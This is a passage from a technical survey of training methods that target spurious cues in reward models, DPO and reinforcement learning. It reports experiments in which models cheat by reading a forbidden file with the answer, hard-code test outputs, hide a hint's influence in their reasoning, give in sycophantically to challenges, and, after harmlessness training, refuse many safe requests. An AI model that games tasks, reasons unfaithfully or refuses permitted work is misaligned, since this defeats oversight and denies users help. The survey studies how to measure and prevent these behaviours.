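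$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. For a single tie, the second term is smallest at $m = 0$, where it equals 0.69, and it rises to 1.13 at $m = 2$. Near zero it is approximately $0.69 + m^2/8$, so it behaves like a squared influence penalty on everything that distinguishes the two answers.

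Crome doesn't measure the influence or presence of any cue; it only trains on the new pairs. A reward can also satisfy every tie and still favour longer answers. For example, if the reward were relevance multiplied by length, both answers would score zero under an unrelated question, but longer answers to the right question would still score higher. Only pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one can rule this out.

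Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method that also uses answers out of context. These are RewardBench accuracies for Bradley–Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B:

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
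| Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM comes from safety questions, and it does worse than RRM on both kinds of chat. reWordBench is a better test of reliance on cues. It alters test items without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With a model that reads both answers together, Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% on the altered items, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of the fragility remained.

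The ties contributed to this robustness, since every version of Crome with ties did better than a version with only the quality edits. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench. Ties made by rewriting the rejected answer until its content matched the chosen answer's gave the best results on reWordBench.

Crome's performance also depends on the quality of the rewriting model. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller open model Gemma-3-27B lowered the RewardBench average from 87.8% to 85.2% for the reward model that reads both answers together, which still beat RRM's 82.5%. Some of Crome's gain may therefore come from knowledge passed on by a stronger language model.

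### Dividing the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues change the reward model's architecture instead of its data. Their *CausalRM* takes the activation $h$ that would normally feed the reward and splits it into two codes: $z^c$, which should contain the reasons for a preference, and $z^{n}$, which should contain everything else. The reward is a linear function of $z^c$ alone. Several terms in the loss shape the split:

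$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}(z^c) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{KL}(z^{n}) + \lambda_3 \|h - \hat h\|^2 - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each code can hold, and the next term requires that the codes together can be used to reconstruct the original activation as $\hat h$. In the last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss of a second network that learns to predict the preference from $z^{n}$, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

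This last term measures presence, or how well the preference can be predicted from $z^{n}$, rather than the influence of a cue. Nothing in the loss identifies which features are cues, so the split alone can't distinguish cues from core features. For example, if longer answers win more often in training, length helps the second network predict the preference, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from $z^{n}$. The reconstruction term then favours keeping it in $z^c$, where it can affect the reward.

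The measured results are nevertheless good. On the dialogue test with the planted phrase, Yang, Yang and colleagues compared each model with the same kind of model trained on unaltered data. The ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM lost 1.7. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the representation but does not divide the representation, lost 4.0. InfoRM therefore achieved about three-quarters of CausalRM's improvement over the ordinary model, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from limiting information.

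CausalRM was also more accurate than ordinary training on unfamiliar dialogue data without planted cues (62.3% compared with 59.7%). In mathematics, its average reward hardly varied with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups, while the other models tended to score long answers lower. This comparison uses different answers at each length, so it is weaker evidence about reliance on length than changing the length of a single answer would be. The standard deviation also depends on how widely a model's rewards vary overall.

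### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the core feature. If an answer addresses its prompt, it should be possible to work out from the answer roughly what the prompt was. Politeness and padding don't help with that. Their method, *CARP*, trains a linear decoder to predict the prompt's embedding $e$ (its activation in the middle of a language model) from the answer's sparse autoencoder features $u$. The training data contain four answers to each prompt, so that the decoder learns what they share and ignores their differences in style. The error

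$$d = \|Lu + b - e\|^2$$

is small when the answer reveals its prompt. The decoder then stays fixed while the reward model trains on

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + k\,(d^+ - d^-)\big).$$

If the chosen answer fits the prompt better, $d^+ - d^-$ is negative. If the extra term is $-1$, for example, the reward model needs a margin of 3 to reach the loss that a margin of 2 would ordinarily give, so it learns to separate the two answers further. In theory, the model learns the ordinary reward minus $k d$, and subtracting $k d$ gives a bonus to answers that reveal their prompts.

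CARP also measures whether a feature is present, in this case the core feature, by testing whether the prompt's intent can be inferred from the answer. Its error doesn't measure what influences the reward. The error does distinguish substance from style, since on 300 test items the original answer had a lower error than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it did no better than chance, at 48.7%, between chosen and rejected answers, so it doesn't measure quality and can only supplement the preference labels.

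With Gemma-2-9B, CARP raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, mostly by improving accuracy on reasoning questions. Lu and colleagues also compared long and short versions of the same answers. The ordinary reward model scored one length higher in about three-quarters of cases; with CARP, the split was 48 to 52. CARP also raised accuracy from 50.0% to 64.2% in choosing between a long answer that stayed on topic and one that drifted from the question.

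Relevance is the wrong goal for some prompts, and a relevant answer can still be false. The best response to a harmful request may be a refusal, which reveals little about the request. CARP's accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though a rule switches the extra term off when the chosen answer fits its prompt much worse than the rejected one.

Two other methods leave training unchanged and edit the trained reward model's activations whenever it scores an answer, so they are closer to masking than to an influence penalty. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses sparse autoencoder features that respond to formatting, which it identifies using pairs of answers with controlled formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes on individual neurons, using the causal mediation framework described earlier.

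### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

All these methods assume that a cue is visible in the answers, or at least that some pairs contain it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where this assumption fails. They studied OLMo 3, a language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. To measure sycophancy, they took 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, challenged each answer with a reply such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The 7-billion-parameter model switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

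The DPO data contain almost nothing resembling this behaviour. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. None of the 11 shows the model giving in to a false claim. Chosen answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%). When exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

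The source of the answers explains the effect better than their content does. For about half the pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model writes better answers, but it is 22.5 times as sycophantic on this test. DPO increases the probability of whatever is more typical of the large model than of the small one, and that apparently includes habits that don't appear in the answers.

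To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of source models. The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. The original pairing gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, while swapping the labels so that the small model's answers were chosen gave 0.6%. Six other training objectives that contrast chosen and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Ordinary training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase.

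Filtering can't easily fix data like this. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two activations matched the change that DPO had caused in the model. Removing the top 60,000 pairs had little effect. A random sample of about 75,000 pairs still produced the full increase, so the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

DPO does not always have this effect. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three open models at different stages of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3, which rose by only 2 to 4 points on these benchmarks. The large jump thus depends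 on how one measures sycophancy. It also depends on the data. Blank and colleagues found that DPO slightly lowered sycophancy in Tülu 3, whose DPO answers came from a broad mix of sources, but that DPO on new answers from the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

### Penalising the margin in OLMo

Fel and colleagues chose the OLMo case because the usual remedies had little in the data to act on. A language model judge marked fewer than 1% of the DPO answers as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than chosen ones. But the model's activations contain a direction that represents giving in to the user, and the researchers could penalise that direction's influence on the margin between chosen and rejected answers.

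The researchers computed candidate directions as differences between mean activations and compared them by adding each one to the model's activations. The best direction was computed from the model before DPO, using replies that give in ("You're right, I apologize for the mistake") and replies that hold firm. Shifting the activations along this direction could vary the sycophancy rate from 0% to 90%.

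The penalty is the gradient × input measure, with the preference margin as the score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\langle \nabla_z m, v\rangle\,\langle z, v\rangle\big)^2\big].$$

The model can still represent agreement and learn from every pair. The loss rises only if the activation's coordinate along $v$ contributes to the preference for one answer over the other.

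In one run, Fel and colleagues trained the 7B model on 124,942 pairs from the two Qwen models with $\lambda = 0.3$, and applied the penalty after layer 17 of 32. They computed $v$ from 4,706 conversations in which the model had either held to a correct answer or abandoned it, and recomputed it every ten training steps. Within each answer, the penalty averaged only the top 10% of word positions.

The goal was to keep the capability gains of ordinary DPO without making the model more sycophantic. The gradient × input penalty came close to this on the 7B model, which kept DPO's gains on six benchmarks while its sycophancy stayed near the level before DPO. The method also worked on the 13B OLMo 2 and the 32B OLMo 3, though the 32B result is less certain because DPO raised that model's sycophancy less. The best $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 1 at every size, so it needed little tuning, unlike the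 penalties for image networks.

The alternatives did worse:

- *Filtering* out 30,000 pairs that matched the direction reduced sycophancy only slightly.
- *Reward shaping*, here an adjustment to individual examples according to how sycophantic they appear, gave up capability along with sycophancy.
- *Inoculation prompting*, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the model doesn't learn to show it unprompted, made the same trade.
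- *Preventative steering*, which adds the direction to the activations during training so that the weights have less reason to change along it, did better than these but not as well as the penalty.

Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting had about the same effect as lowering the learning rate, which makes the model learn less of everything. Other forms of the influence penalty, including swaps and added noise, were also disappointing. The result for swaps is surprising because they had been the best penalty at an intermediate layer on Waterbirds.

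Fel and colleagues suspect, though they did not test this, that the weaker methods need some visible trace of the behaviour in the data to cancel it, and this data contains hardly any. They suggest that gradient × input and preventative steering strongly change the direction of the weight updates, so the model learns only in directions that don't involve sycophancy.

The formulas for affine readouts suggest another possible factor. For the same weight $k$ along the cue, the average swap penalty is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)\,k^2$ and the average gradient × input penalty is $\mathbb{E}(a^2)\,k^2$. If almost no training answer is sycophantic, the coordinate $a$ may barely vary while its average is far from zero. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, $2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is 0.5 and $\mathbb{E}(a^2)$ is about 25, so at the same $\lambda$ the swap penalty would be about 50 times weaker than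 the gradient × input penalty. This can't be the full explanation, since a larger $\lambda$ would compensate for it and the size of a noise penalty doesn't depend on how $a$ varies.

The penalty mostly changed the layers just before the one it was applied to. When Fel and colleagues copied five adjacent layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model, the hybrid reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and its average benchmark score stayed within 0.6 points. Copying single layers that came after the penalised one had no effect.

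The experiment tests one narrow kind of sycophancy. The conversations used to define the direction had the same form as those in the test, a multiple-choice question followed by a challenge, but with different questions. Pinpoint tuning also reduced this kind of capitulation, but it barely changed how often a model echoed the user's opinions. A penalty during DPO can at best prevent the sycophancy that DPO would add, which is a small part of the total on the benchmarks of Yang, Zehr and colleagues.

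## How can influence scores shape the reward in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. The model, called the *policy*, makes an attempt, a reward function gives it a number, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. The reward is often just 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, so an attempt that gets there by a shortcut earns as much as one that solves the problem. *Reward shaping* adds a term that favours or discourages a way of solving the task:

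$$r' = r - \lambda s,$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s$ is a score for the unwanted shortcut, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. The score only has to be a number. Training doesn't need its derivative, so it can be a count or a yes-or-no judgement, which would not work in an influence penalty.

### How the score changes what training reinforces

Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which doesn't change its sign.

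Take a group of four attempts with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, where the first attempt used a forbidden shortcut. Suppose a detector gives that attempt a raw score of 1 and the others 0. Standardising these scores (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) gives 1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for the rest. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the shaped rewards are:

| Attempt | $r$ | $s$ | $r'$ | Advantage without shaping | Advantage with shaping |
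|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by the shortcut | 1 | 1.73 | 0.31 | +0.25 | −0.44 |
| Correct, honest | 1 | −0.58 | 1.23 | +0.25 | +0.48 |
| Correct, honest | 1 | −0.58 | 1.23 | +0.25 | +0.48 |
| Wrong, honest | 0 | −0.58 | 0.23 | −0.75 | −0.52 |

Training without reward shaping reinforces the shortcut exactly as much as solutions that don't use it, but adding shaping makes training discourage the shortcut almost as strongly as a wrong answer.

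The size of the penalty depends on how common the shortcut is. If a share $p$ of the attempts use it and the detector is always right, the standardised scores of the two kinds of attempt differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $p = 0.15$, using the shortcut lowers the reward by 1.12, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. At $p = 0.5$ it lowers the reward by only 0.8, so a correct answer reached by the shortcut still scores higher than a wrong answer reached without it. If every attempt uses the shortcut, there are no other attempts to compare them with, and the penalty can't discourage it. Shaping therefore works best if it starts before most attempts use the shortcut.

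Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, justify the subtraction with a standard result about reinforcement learning that also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. If $\beta$ is the strength of that second penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose that flattery adds 0.5 to an answer's reward and that $\beta = 0.25$. Training then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer, relative to an equally good plain one, by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If the flattering answer also scores 1 higher on $s$, subtracting $0.5\,s$ removes this advantage completely, and subtracting $s$ cuts the odds to about a seventh of what they were at the start.

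To test this, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence in 5% of the data used to train Llama-3.1-8B. Shaping the reward during preference training substantially reduced these traits. The OLMo experiment showed that reward shaping works much less well when hardly any individual answers display the trait.

### A presence score against cheating

The score $s$ can measure presence or influence. A developer who wants to prevent the model from opening a forbidden file can use a presence score, because opening the file is part of the attempt itself. An influence score is necessary when the developer cares how the model arrived at its answer, because the model could write the same text whether it computed the answer honestly or took a shortcut.

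Fel and colleagues used presence scores to stop Qwen3.5-9B from cheating at *Countdown*, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model read the numbers from one file and submitted arithmetic expressions. The prompt gave only a range that contained the target and told the model not to read a second file, which held the exact target. Failure earned no reward, and a solution on the $n$th try earned $0.8 + 0.2/n$, which is 1 for the first try and 0.9 for the second.

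They found a direction for cheating at layer 19 in two ways. They trained a probe on the model's own permitted and forbidden file accesses, and they also took the difference of means between honest and cheating solutions to general programming tasks, written separately from this experiment. An attempt's score was its highest value along the direction at any word position. They standardised the scores within groups of 32 attempts and set $\lambda = 0.4$. In groups where the rewards varied little, they reduced $\lambda$, down to zero if all rewards were equal. Without this reduction, standardisation would have magnified small random differences between the scores and made them the only thing the policy could learn from.

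With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the share that solved the problem without opening it fell to zero. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Every version that penalised a real cheating direction almost stopped the model from opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end of training 96–98% of attempts solved the problem without opening it.

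Discarding the attempts in which the model peeked worked in only one of three training runs. In the group of four above, discarding the first attempt leaves rewards of 1, 1 and 0, so nothing directly lowers the probability of the shortcut. The baselines did not include a fixed penalty for opening the file, which a simple rule could apply in this environment, so the experiment doesn't show that an internal score is better than such a rule. An internal score would have an advantage where nobody can write the rule, and the direction from general programming tasks is some evidence that it can work there.

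"Honest" also has a narrow meaning here. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could always answer correctly by learning this pattern instead of opening the file. Penalizing one shortcut does not prevent the model from learning another that the influence score doesn't detect.

The effect carried over to a task outside the training. Fel and colleagues gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with the best move stored in a forbidden file. The original model peeked at the file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% without peeking. After ordinary GRPO on Countdown, it peeked in 99% and solved 1% without peeking. After training with the shaped reward, it peeked in at most 0.4%. The share solved without peeking rose to 48–60% when the score came from the policy's own activations, and to 71% when it came from a separate frozen model that read the attempts. The original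 model had solved about 37% of the puzzles on which it didn't peek, so less peeking alone doesn't explain the rise.

In one version, the researchers also let gradients flow through the score. Training then changes which attempts the policy makes and also changes the activations so that the same attempt scores lower. Both versions stopped the cheating but affected the probe differently, as the next section explains.

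### When the score supplies the reward

For some goals, there is no cheap task reward to subtract from. Checking whether a long answer is factually correct, for example, takes a strong model with web search. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this checking with probes on a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT. The probes had learned from the judgements of a larger model that could search the web. During training:

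1. One probe marked the factual claims in an answer, and another estimated which of them were false.
2. The policy chose to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim, and wrote a short intervention.
3. A further probe scored how well the intervention resolved the problem.
4. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for being legible and on topic.

Here the policy gets a higher reward when the probe detects the wanted property. A probe score cost about a ninetieth as much as a judgement with web search. The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model and kept its performance on standard benchmarks. However, only 10 of the 58 points came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The untrained model, using the same probes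 to prompt its corrections, already made roughly 31% fewer false claims, so training contributed perhaps half of the total reduction.

In a harmlessness experiment, Fel and colleagues used an internal score as the entire reward. They trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B without its safety behaviour on harmful requests, and penalised a direction that separated harmful from safe answers. To compute the score, they ran the answers through a frozen copy of the original model. Harmfulness on a standard set of requests fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

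The models also refused more harmless requests. Mistral's answer rate on safe prompts fell from 98% to 80%, and Llama's from 98% to 86%. The researchers had considered only versions that answered at least 80% of these prompts. On other safe prompts, which were not used to choose the versions, Mistral's rate fell from 91% to 67%. The reward here included nothing for being helpful, whereas in Countdown a policy that gave up would lose the task reward. With much longer training, the answers to harmful requests became moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. Their harmfulness scores stayed low, but the share of safe prompts answered fell to 40% and 58%.

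### Rewarding answers that depend on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. But a model can get its answer directly from the prompt, for instance from a hint, and write plausible reasoning that has no effect on the answer. In causal mediation terms, the written reasoning is a possible mediator between prompt and answer, and researchers can measure its influence by changing it and seeing how the answer changes. A reward for this influence has the opposite sign, $r' = r + \lambda s$, because the aim is to make the answer depend more on the reasoning.

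Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, change the reasoning by putting its steps in a different order. They treat each line as a step and compute

$$F = \ell(c) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde c_j),$$

where $c$ is the original reasoning, $\tilde c_j$ is a scrambled version, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words) given the question and that reasoning. They use $M = 2$ scrambled versions. If $\ell$ falls from −0.2 to −0.9, then $F = 0.7$, which means that each answer token is about half as likely once the steps are out of order.

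The reward uses only the ranking of these scores among the correct attempts in a group. The lowest gets $\rho = -1$, the highest gets $+1$, and the others are evenly spaced between them. The total reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + 0.2\,\mathbb{1}[\text{right format}] + \lambda\rho,$$

with $\rho = 0$ for wrong attempts. A policy therefore can't gain from a wrong answer that depends heavily on its reasoning.

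Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of logic and number puzzle and tested it on five unfamiliar kinds. They compared CRoS with rewards based on other changes to the reasoning. Two of these are based on cutting the reasoning short, and measure either how often the answer changes or how far the original answer's probability falls. A third is based on inserting mistakes, and a fourth on whether another model can find the answer from the reasoning alone. All figures are percentages. The hint column shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, counting only cases in which the hint changed the model's answer.

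| Reward | Trained puzzles correct | New puzzles correct | Hint acknowledged | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.0 | 37.0 | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Correctness only | 34.5 | 41.8 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| + cutting short, changed answers | 33.0 | 34.2 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| + cutting short, probability | 32.5 | 34.2 | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| + inserted mistakes | 34.5 | 43.0 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| + sufficiency for another model | 31.0 | 43.8 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
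| + scrambling (CRoS) | 34.5 | 46.8 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

CRoS did best on new puzzles, and according to the paper, it kept its advantage with a 12-billion-parameter model and with other training puzzles. But with 500 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so CRoS's three-point lead over the sufficiency reward is uncertain. The higher rate of acknowledging hints is a much larger effect.

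The last column shows that a model can come to depend more on its reasoning and also more on a cue. Suppose the answer's score is $u c + d h$, where $h$ is the hint and $c$ is the content of the reasoning, and the hint changes $c$ by $k h$. The hint's total effect is then $k u + d$, which is 1 when $k = 0.5$, $u = 1$ and $d = 0.5$. If training doubles $u$ and halves $d$, the answer depends more on the reasoning and less directly on the hint, but the hint's total effect rises to 1.25. CRoS also made the model less likely to decline questions that have no good answer. Its refusal rate on one set of impossible questions fell from 11.3% to 4.0%.

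The CRoS score also doesn't directly measure how much the policy relies on its own reasoning, because the log-probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model from before training. A policy could learn to settle on the answer immediately and then write a well-ordered explanation, and it would still score highly if the original model needed that explanation to predict the answer. Using a frozen copy prevents the policy from changing how the score is computed, but it means the reward measures how useful the text is to another model.

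### Removing steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, propose a more direct test of each step. Their method, *contrastive step reinforcement* (CoSR), removes a random step from the reasoning and asks the policy for its answer again. The policy gains reward if the answer changes and loses reward if it stays the same. A second version adds the constraint

$$V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\|\,P_\theta(y \mid x, c_{-i})\big)\big] \ge V_{\min},$$

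where $c_{-i}$ is the reasoning without step $i$ and KL measures how far two probability distributions differ. The constraint is meant to stop the answer from becoming independent of the steps.

Basu and Chakraborty tested both versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 200 school mathematics problems. The average reward was −0.141 with the step reward and −0.129 with the constraint added, compared with −0.343 for training on correctness alone. These averages come from different reward functions, so they don't show that the policy improved. Basu and Chakraborty don't report accuracy or the share of necessary steps after training.

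The constraint also had no effect. Its threshold, $V_{\min}$, was −0.05, but a KL divergence is never negative, so no policy could violate it. The measured value of $V$ was $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which suggests that removing a step hardly changed the answer's distribution.

Even a working version of the step reward could penalise solutions that check their answers. If a solution reaches its answer and then confirms it by a second method, removing a step from either part may leave the answer unchanged, so the reward would favour a solution without the check. Patching components one at a time has the same weakness, because when two attention heads carry the same cue, patching either one may leave the output unchanged.

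Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used a similar reward for an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,\mathrm{dep}).$$

Here $\mathrm{dep}$ is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision gets a reward of 1.3 if it depends on the reasoning and 1 otherwise. The macro-F1 of Qwen3-8B's decisions, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training on correctness alone and 0.549 after training with the dependence term. These differences are within the normal variation between training runs.

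They attribute the lack of progress to groups in which every attempt makes the same decision. If that decision is wrong, every reward and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the conversations where it is confidently mistaken. The dependence term can't help because it applies only to correct decisions.

### Measuring the direct path from prompt to answer

Changing the text shows how much the reasoning matters, but it doesn't directly measure how much of the answer comes straight from the prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use gradients inside the model for this. Let $g_t$ be the length of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the embedding of token $t$, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Adding up these lengths separately over the prompt, the reasoning and the answer gives three totals,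 $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$. The two measures are the prompt's share and the reasoning's share of the whole:

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

If the totals are 2 for the prompt, 6 for the reasoning and 2 for the answer, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. A high Grad-DE suggests that the model takes its answer directly from the prompt.

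As a check, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. As expected, both gradient measures ranked Qwen as relying more on its written reasoning, but a measure of necessity that blocks the answer's access to the reasoning gave the opposite order. This test is weak because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank two models correctly half the time.

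They used these measures only to evaluate models. Their training leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the policy learns from it. In their most consistent method, *CoT Gradient*, the model computes its outputs as usual, but only the word positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the weight updates. Other versions block the answer's attention to the prompt during the update, block only the gradient through that attention, or disturb the prompt's internal representation.

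The effects differed between tasks:

- *Arithmetic with hints.* Gemma-3-1B saw hints that were right 75% of the time. Ordinary training reached about 75% accuracy, as a model that always followed the hint would. CoT Gradient was substantially more accurate when the hint was wrong, and the model mentioned the hint more often.
- *Code repair.* Gemma-3-4B could pass the visible tests by hard-coding their answers. With every method, it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. CoT Gradient did not stop the cheating, though it made the model much more likely to write the cheating plan in its reasoning.
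- *Mathematics without hints in training.* With Qwen2.5-7B, CoT Gradient matched ordinary training in accuracy. When the researchers added wrong hints at test time, both versions followed them about equally often, but the CoT Gradient version showed the hint's influence in its reasoning far more often.

Grad-DE generally fell and Grad-Nec rose with CoT Gradient. In two of the three tasks, however, the model used the shortcut about as much as before. Its reasoning did become more informative about the shortcut, which helps a person or program that monitors the reasoning.

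### Using the same kind of score to choose training data

Reinforcement learning is not the only way to use a dependence score. *LIFT*, by Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, uses one to select and weight examples for ordinary fine-tuning. It replaces one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact from a similar field, written in the same style, and lets the model continue from there. The step's score is

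$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, c) - \log p(a \mid q, c^{(i)}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the original answer and $c^{(i)}$ the new reasoning. A score of 2 means that the original answer has become about 7.4 times less likely.

LIFT keeps the altered texts with scores between 0.5 and 8, since scores above 8 usually indicate gibberish. It then trains the model on the text *after* the replaced step and gives higher-scoring examples more weight. For examples with high enough weights, it also adds the correct answer at the end.

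Swaroop and colleagues applied this to three models, and the average score rose on every test. For Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, whose questions require combining facts, it rose from 0.07 to 0.72. This means that replacing a step reduced the probability of the answer by about 7% before and by roughly half afterwards. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for a model fine-tuned only on final answers and then for LIFT. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems.

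| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50 → 41 | 70 → 69 | 77 → 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 → 87 | 97 → 95 | 87 → 91 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90 → 90 | 93 → 93 | 87 → 86 |

Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell by nine points, more than the reported margins of error, although the paper concludes that accuracy did not change significantly. The selection rule may be partly responsible, though nobody tested this. Scores below 0.5 typically occur when the model ignores the irrelevant fact or corrects itself, so LIFT discards many of the examples in which the model recovers from a bad step.

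CRoS, the step-removal rewards and LIFT intervene only on the text. CRoS and LIFT also need the probabilities that a model assigns to answers, but none of these methods examines activations or requires a direction for the cue. The presence scores for cheating, false claims and harm are computed from activations, but they don't test whether the detected concept affects the output. Only the gradient measures of Jia and colleagues, among the methods in this section, measure influence inside the model, and the reward did not use them.

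### Raising the score without reasoning better

A dependence reward, given when cutting the reasoning short changes the answer, can make reasoning worse because guessing is an easier way to earn it. Suppose the policy writes nothing useful and guesses at random among four answers. If its reasoning is cut short and it guesses again, the answer changes three times in four. A policy that has firmly established the right answer halfway through will usually repeat it. Among correct attempts, the reward therefore favours lucky guesses over well-reasoned answers.

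Yu and colleagues found signs of this with both rewards based on cutting the reasoning short. Average reasoning length fell to 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for training on correctness alone. Only 27% and 30% of the texts explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for CRoS. The shorter reasoning was not simply more efficient, because accuracy on new puzzles fell below that of the untrained model.

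Rewards based on inserted mistakes have a different loophole. A policy that notices and corrects an inserted mistake will keep its answer, so it receives less reward than a policy that continues from the mistake. With this reward, 12% of texts contained words that signal self-correction, such as "wait", compared with 18% when only correctness was rewarded. On Countdown problems, 31% of steps tried out a calculation, compared with 80% when only correctness was rewarded.

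Scrambling avoids some of these incentives because it keeps the content of every step. After training with CRoS, the reasoning was almost as long as after ordinary training, at 1,762 tokens, and the model tried out a calculation in 74% of steps. Yu and colleagues also inserted a sentence that revealed the answer at different places in the reasoning. Across these places, the CRoS score ranged from 0.07 to 0.12, and the score for inserted mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The scores have different units, and CRoS varied slightly more in relative terms.

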